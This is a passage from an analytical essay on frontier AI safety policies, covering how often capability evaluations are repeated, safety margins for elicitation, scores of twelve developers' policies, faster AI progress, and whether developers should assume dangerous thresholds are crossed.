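OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both sets of rules, so the framework shows how one company interprets them. For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

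OpenAI therefore has to make a decision within six months, but it can do so without repeating its tests. The first exception also leaves a gap, because a model's own capabilities may stay the same for six months while outsiders find better ways to train or prompt it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it may run lighter tests if it has reason to believe a model's risk has changed. Those tests could catch such cases, but they are optional.

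The California law may also discourage companies from writing numbers into their frameworks. An evaluator can check whether a company kept a sixfold buffer, and a regulator could fine it for failing to, but it is hard to show that a company failed to keep an "appropriate" buffer.

### How twelve policies score

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve developers have published safety policies, most of which compare test results with capability thresholds. Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Four of the criteria directly concern the margin.

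| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that elicitation matches what attackers could do | OpenAI 90% | Five companies at 0% |
| Saying how often tests take place | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Allowing for gains from later training and software | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Tracking outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50% | Ten at 10% or below |

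Naver, a South Korean company, scored well on testing frequency because it commits to testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Microsoft commits to testing at least every six months and cites progress in fine-tuning and tools as a reason. Few other companies link how often they test to the gains that the tests are meant to catch.

The scores are from 2025 and measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Anthropic scored 100% for fixed intervals in both time and compute, but it has since rewritten the policy. Still, Stelling and colleagues found that more than half of the companies said almost nothing about later gains, so outsiders can't check any margin those companies keep for them.

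### Faster progress and the time between tests

Any fixed interval depends on an assumed rate of progress, and the rate has changed. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

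Anthropic's policy has a threshold that the company treats as met if it observes or expects a doubling of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

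In Anthropic's illustration of its definition of doubling, a normal year of progress is equivalent to scaling a model up ninefold, through more computing power and better algorithms together. A year at double the pace is equivalent to scaling it up 81-fold. By this measure, the old sixfold buffer would last almost ten months at the normal pace and a little under five at the doubled one, so a six-month interval between evaluations would be short enough only at the normal pace.

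In the four-point example, too, if the adversary's supply of examples doubles every six months instead of every year, a six-month interval adds five points to the forecast instead of three, and the 400-task model's clearance lasts about five weeks.

METR measured how fast one developer's models improve, which is weak direct evidence of how fast an outsider's fine-tuning improves. The finding is most relevant to how often Anthropic should test its own new models. Outsiders benefit from such progress later, but the UK AI Security Institute found open models only four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. A developer should therefore test more often as soon as its own progress speeds up, without waiting for evidence that attackers have caught up.

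Testing more often shortens the time that a sudden jump in capability goes unnoticed, but it can't give warning of one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

The alternative is to slow progress itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI-driven research, and suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can keep up. Such a pause gives evaluators more time before outsiders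 can use a new model, but it does nothing about models whose weights are already public.

### Where should elicitation stop?

One objection to this calculation is that it depends on an arbitrary decision about when to stop elicitation. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's testers, and there is always another prompt, dataset or training method to try. An evaluator could therefore get a comfortable margin just by stopping early.

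An evaluator can partly settle when to stop by fixing the adversary's budget in advance, for example at 2,000 examples. They stop once they have used that budget or their forecast covers it, and others can dispute the figure. The evaluator should also publish how the score rose with effort. If the last doubling of effort added six points, they stopped too early. A gain of half a point would be more reassuring, though the score could still rise after a plateau.

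Testers can also make up for limited effort by giving themselves advantages. Shah and colleagues recommend this for tests of safeguards, where testers might know exactly how the defences work or face weaker versions of them. A capability test could similarly give the evaluator better data than the adversary is likely to have, or solutions from a stronger model.

For some skills, the developer probably tries harder than anyone else to train them into a model. Google argues that other groups are unlikely to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence of what its models can do. That argument is reasonable for AI research, but it fails for biological weapons because the developer deliberately puts in much less effort than an attacker would.

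None of this accounts for methods that nobody has invented yet, so the allowance for them will remain a judgement. Stating it as a number at least lets others dispute it.

### The cost of a wide margin

In the example with 400 tasks, the forecast gain, noise and better methods come to a margin of 22 points, so a model would have to score 48% or less after 800 examples to pass. With 50 tasks, the margin is 31 points and the highest passing score falls to 39%. Margins this wide will stop many models that would never have reached 70%. If they stop every new model, evaluators can no longer use the test to identify which ones need attention.

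Unneeded safeguards waste compute and obstruct legitimate work. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. Restrictions on cybersecurity skills also hinder network defenders, who far outnumber the attackers the restrictions are meant for.

The evaluator can often narrow the margin cheaply. Going from 50 tasks to 400 narrows it by nine points and costs much less than permanent monitoring would. The developer can also make a wide margin much easier to accept by starting with a mild response, such as another month of testing. Google, for example, assesses a model more closely when it reaches an alert threshold and decides on safeguards afterwards.

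### Assuming that the threshold has been crossed

If the margin is so uncertain, a developer could skip the forecast and treat the model as dangerous unless the developer can show otherwise. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with its unreleased model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the company's Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

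The cautious assumption was correct in this case, though one case can't show how often it will be. It also takes much less work, because the evaluator doesn't have to choose a law or create a more dangerous copy of the model. Showing that a model is below a threshold is also getting harder. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

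Whether a developer should assume a crossing depends on how likely it is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an undetected crossing would do 50 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent all of it. The developer should then assume a crossing whenever its probability is above 2%. If the power law is right, the chance that the model's true score reaches 70% within 2,000 examples is about 17% with a 50-task test and 0.3% with a 400-task test, so only the larger test would justify leaving the safeguards off.

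That conclusion depends on nobody finding a better method. If the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone finds an improvement that adds nine points, the probability of crossing the threshold on the 400-task test rises from 0.3% to about 18%, and the developer should assume the threshold has been crossed. In this example, the judgement about methods more than cancels the benefit of the larger test.

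Assuming that a model crosses the threshold is most practical when the developer runs it on its own computers, because the developer can add safeguards and later remove them. If the weights are published, other people can remove the safeguards, so the same assumption effectively rules out release. A careful forecast is therefore most valuable for open models, since the developer would otherwise give up all the benefits of release because of a crossing that might not happen.
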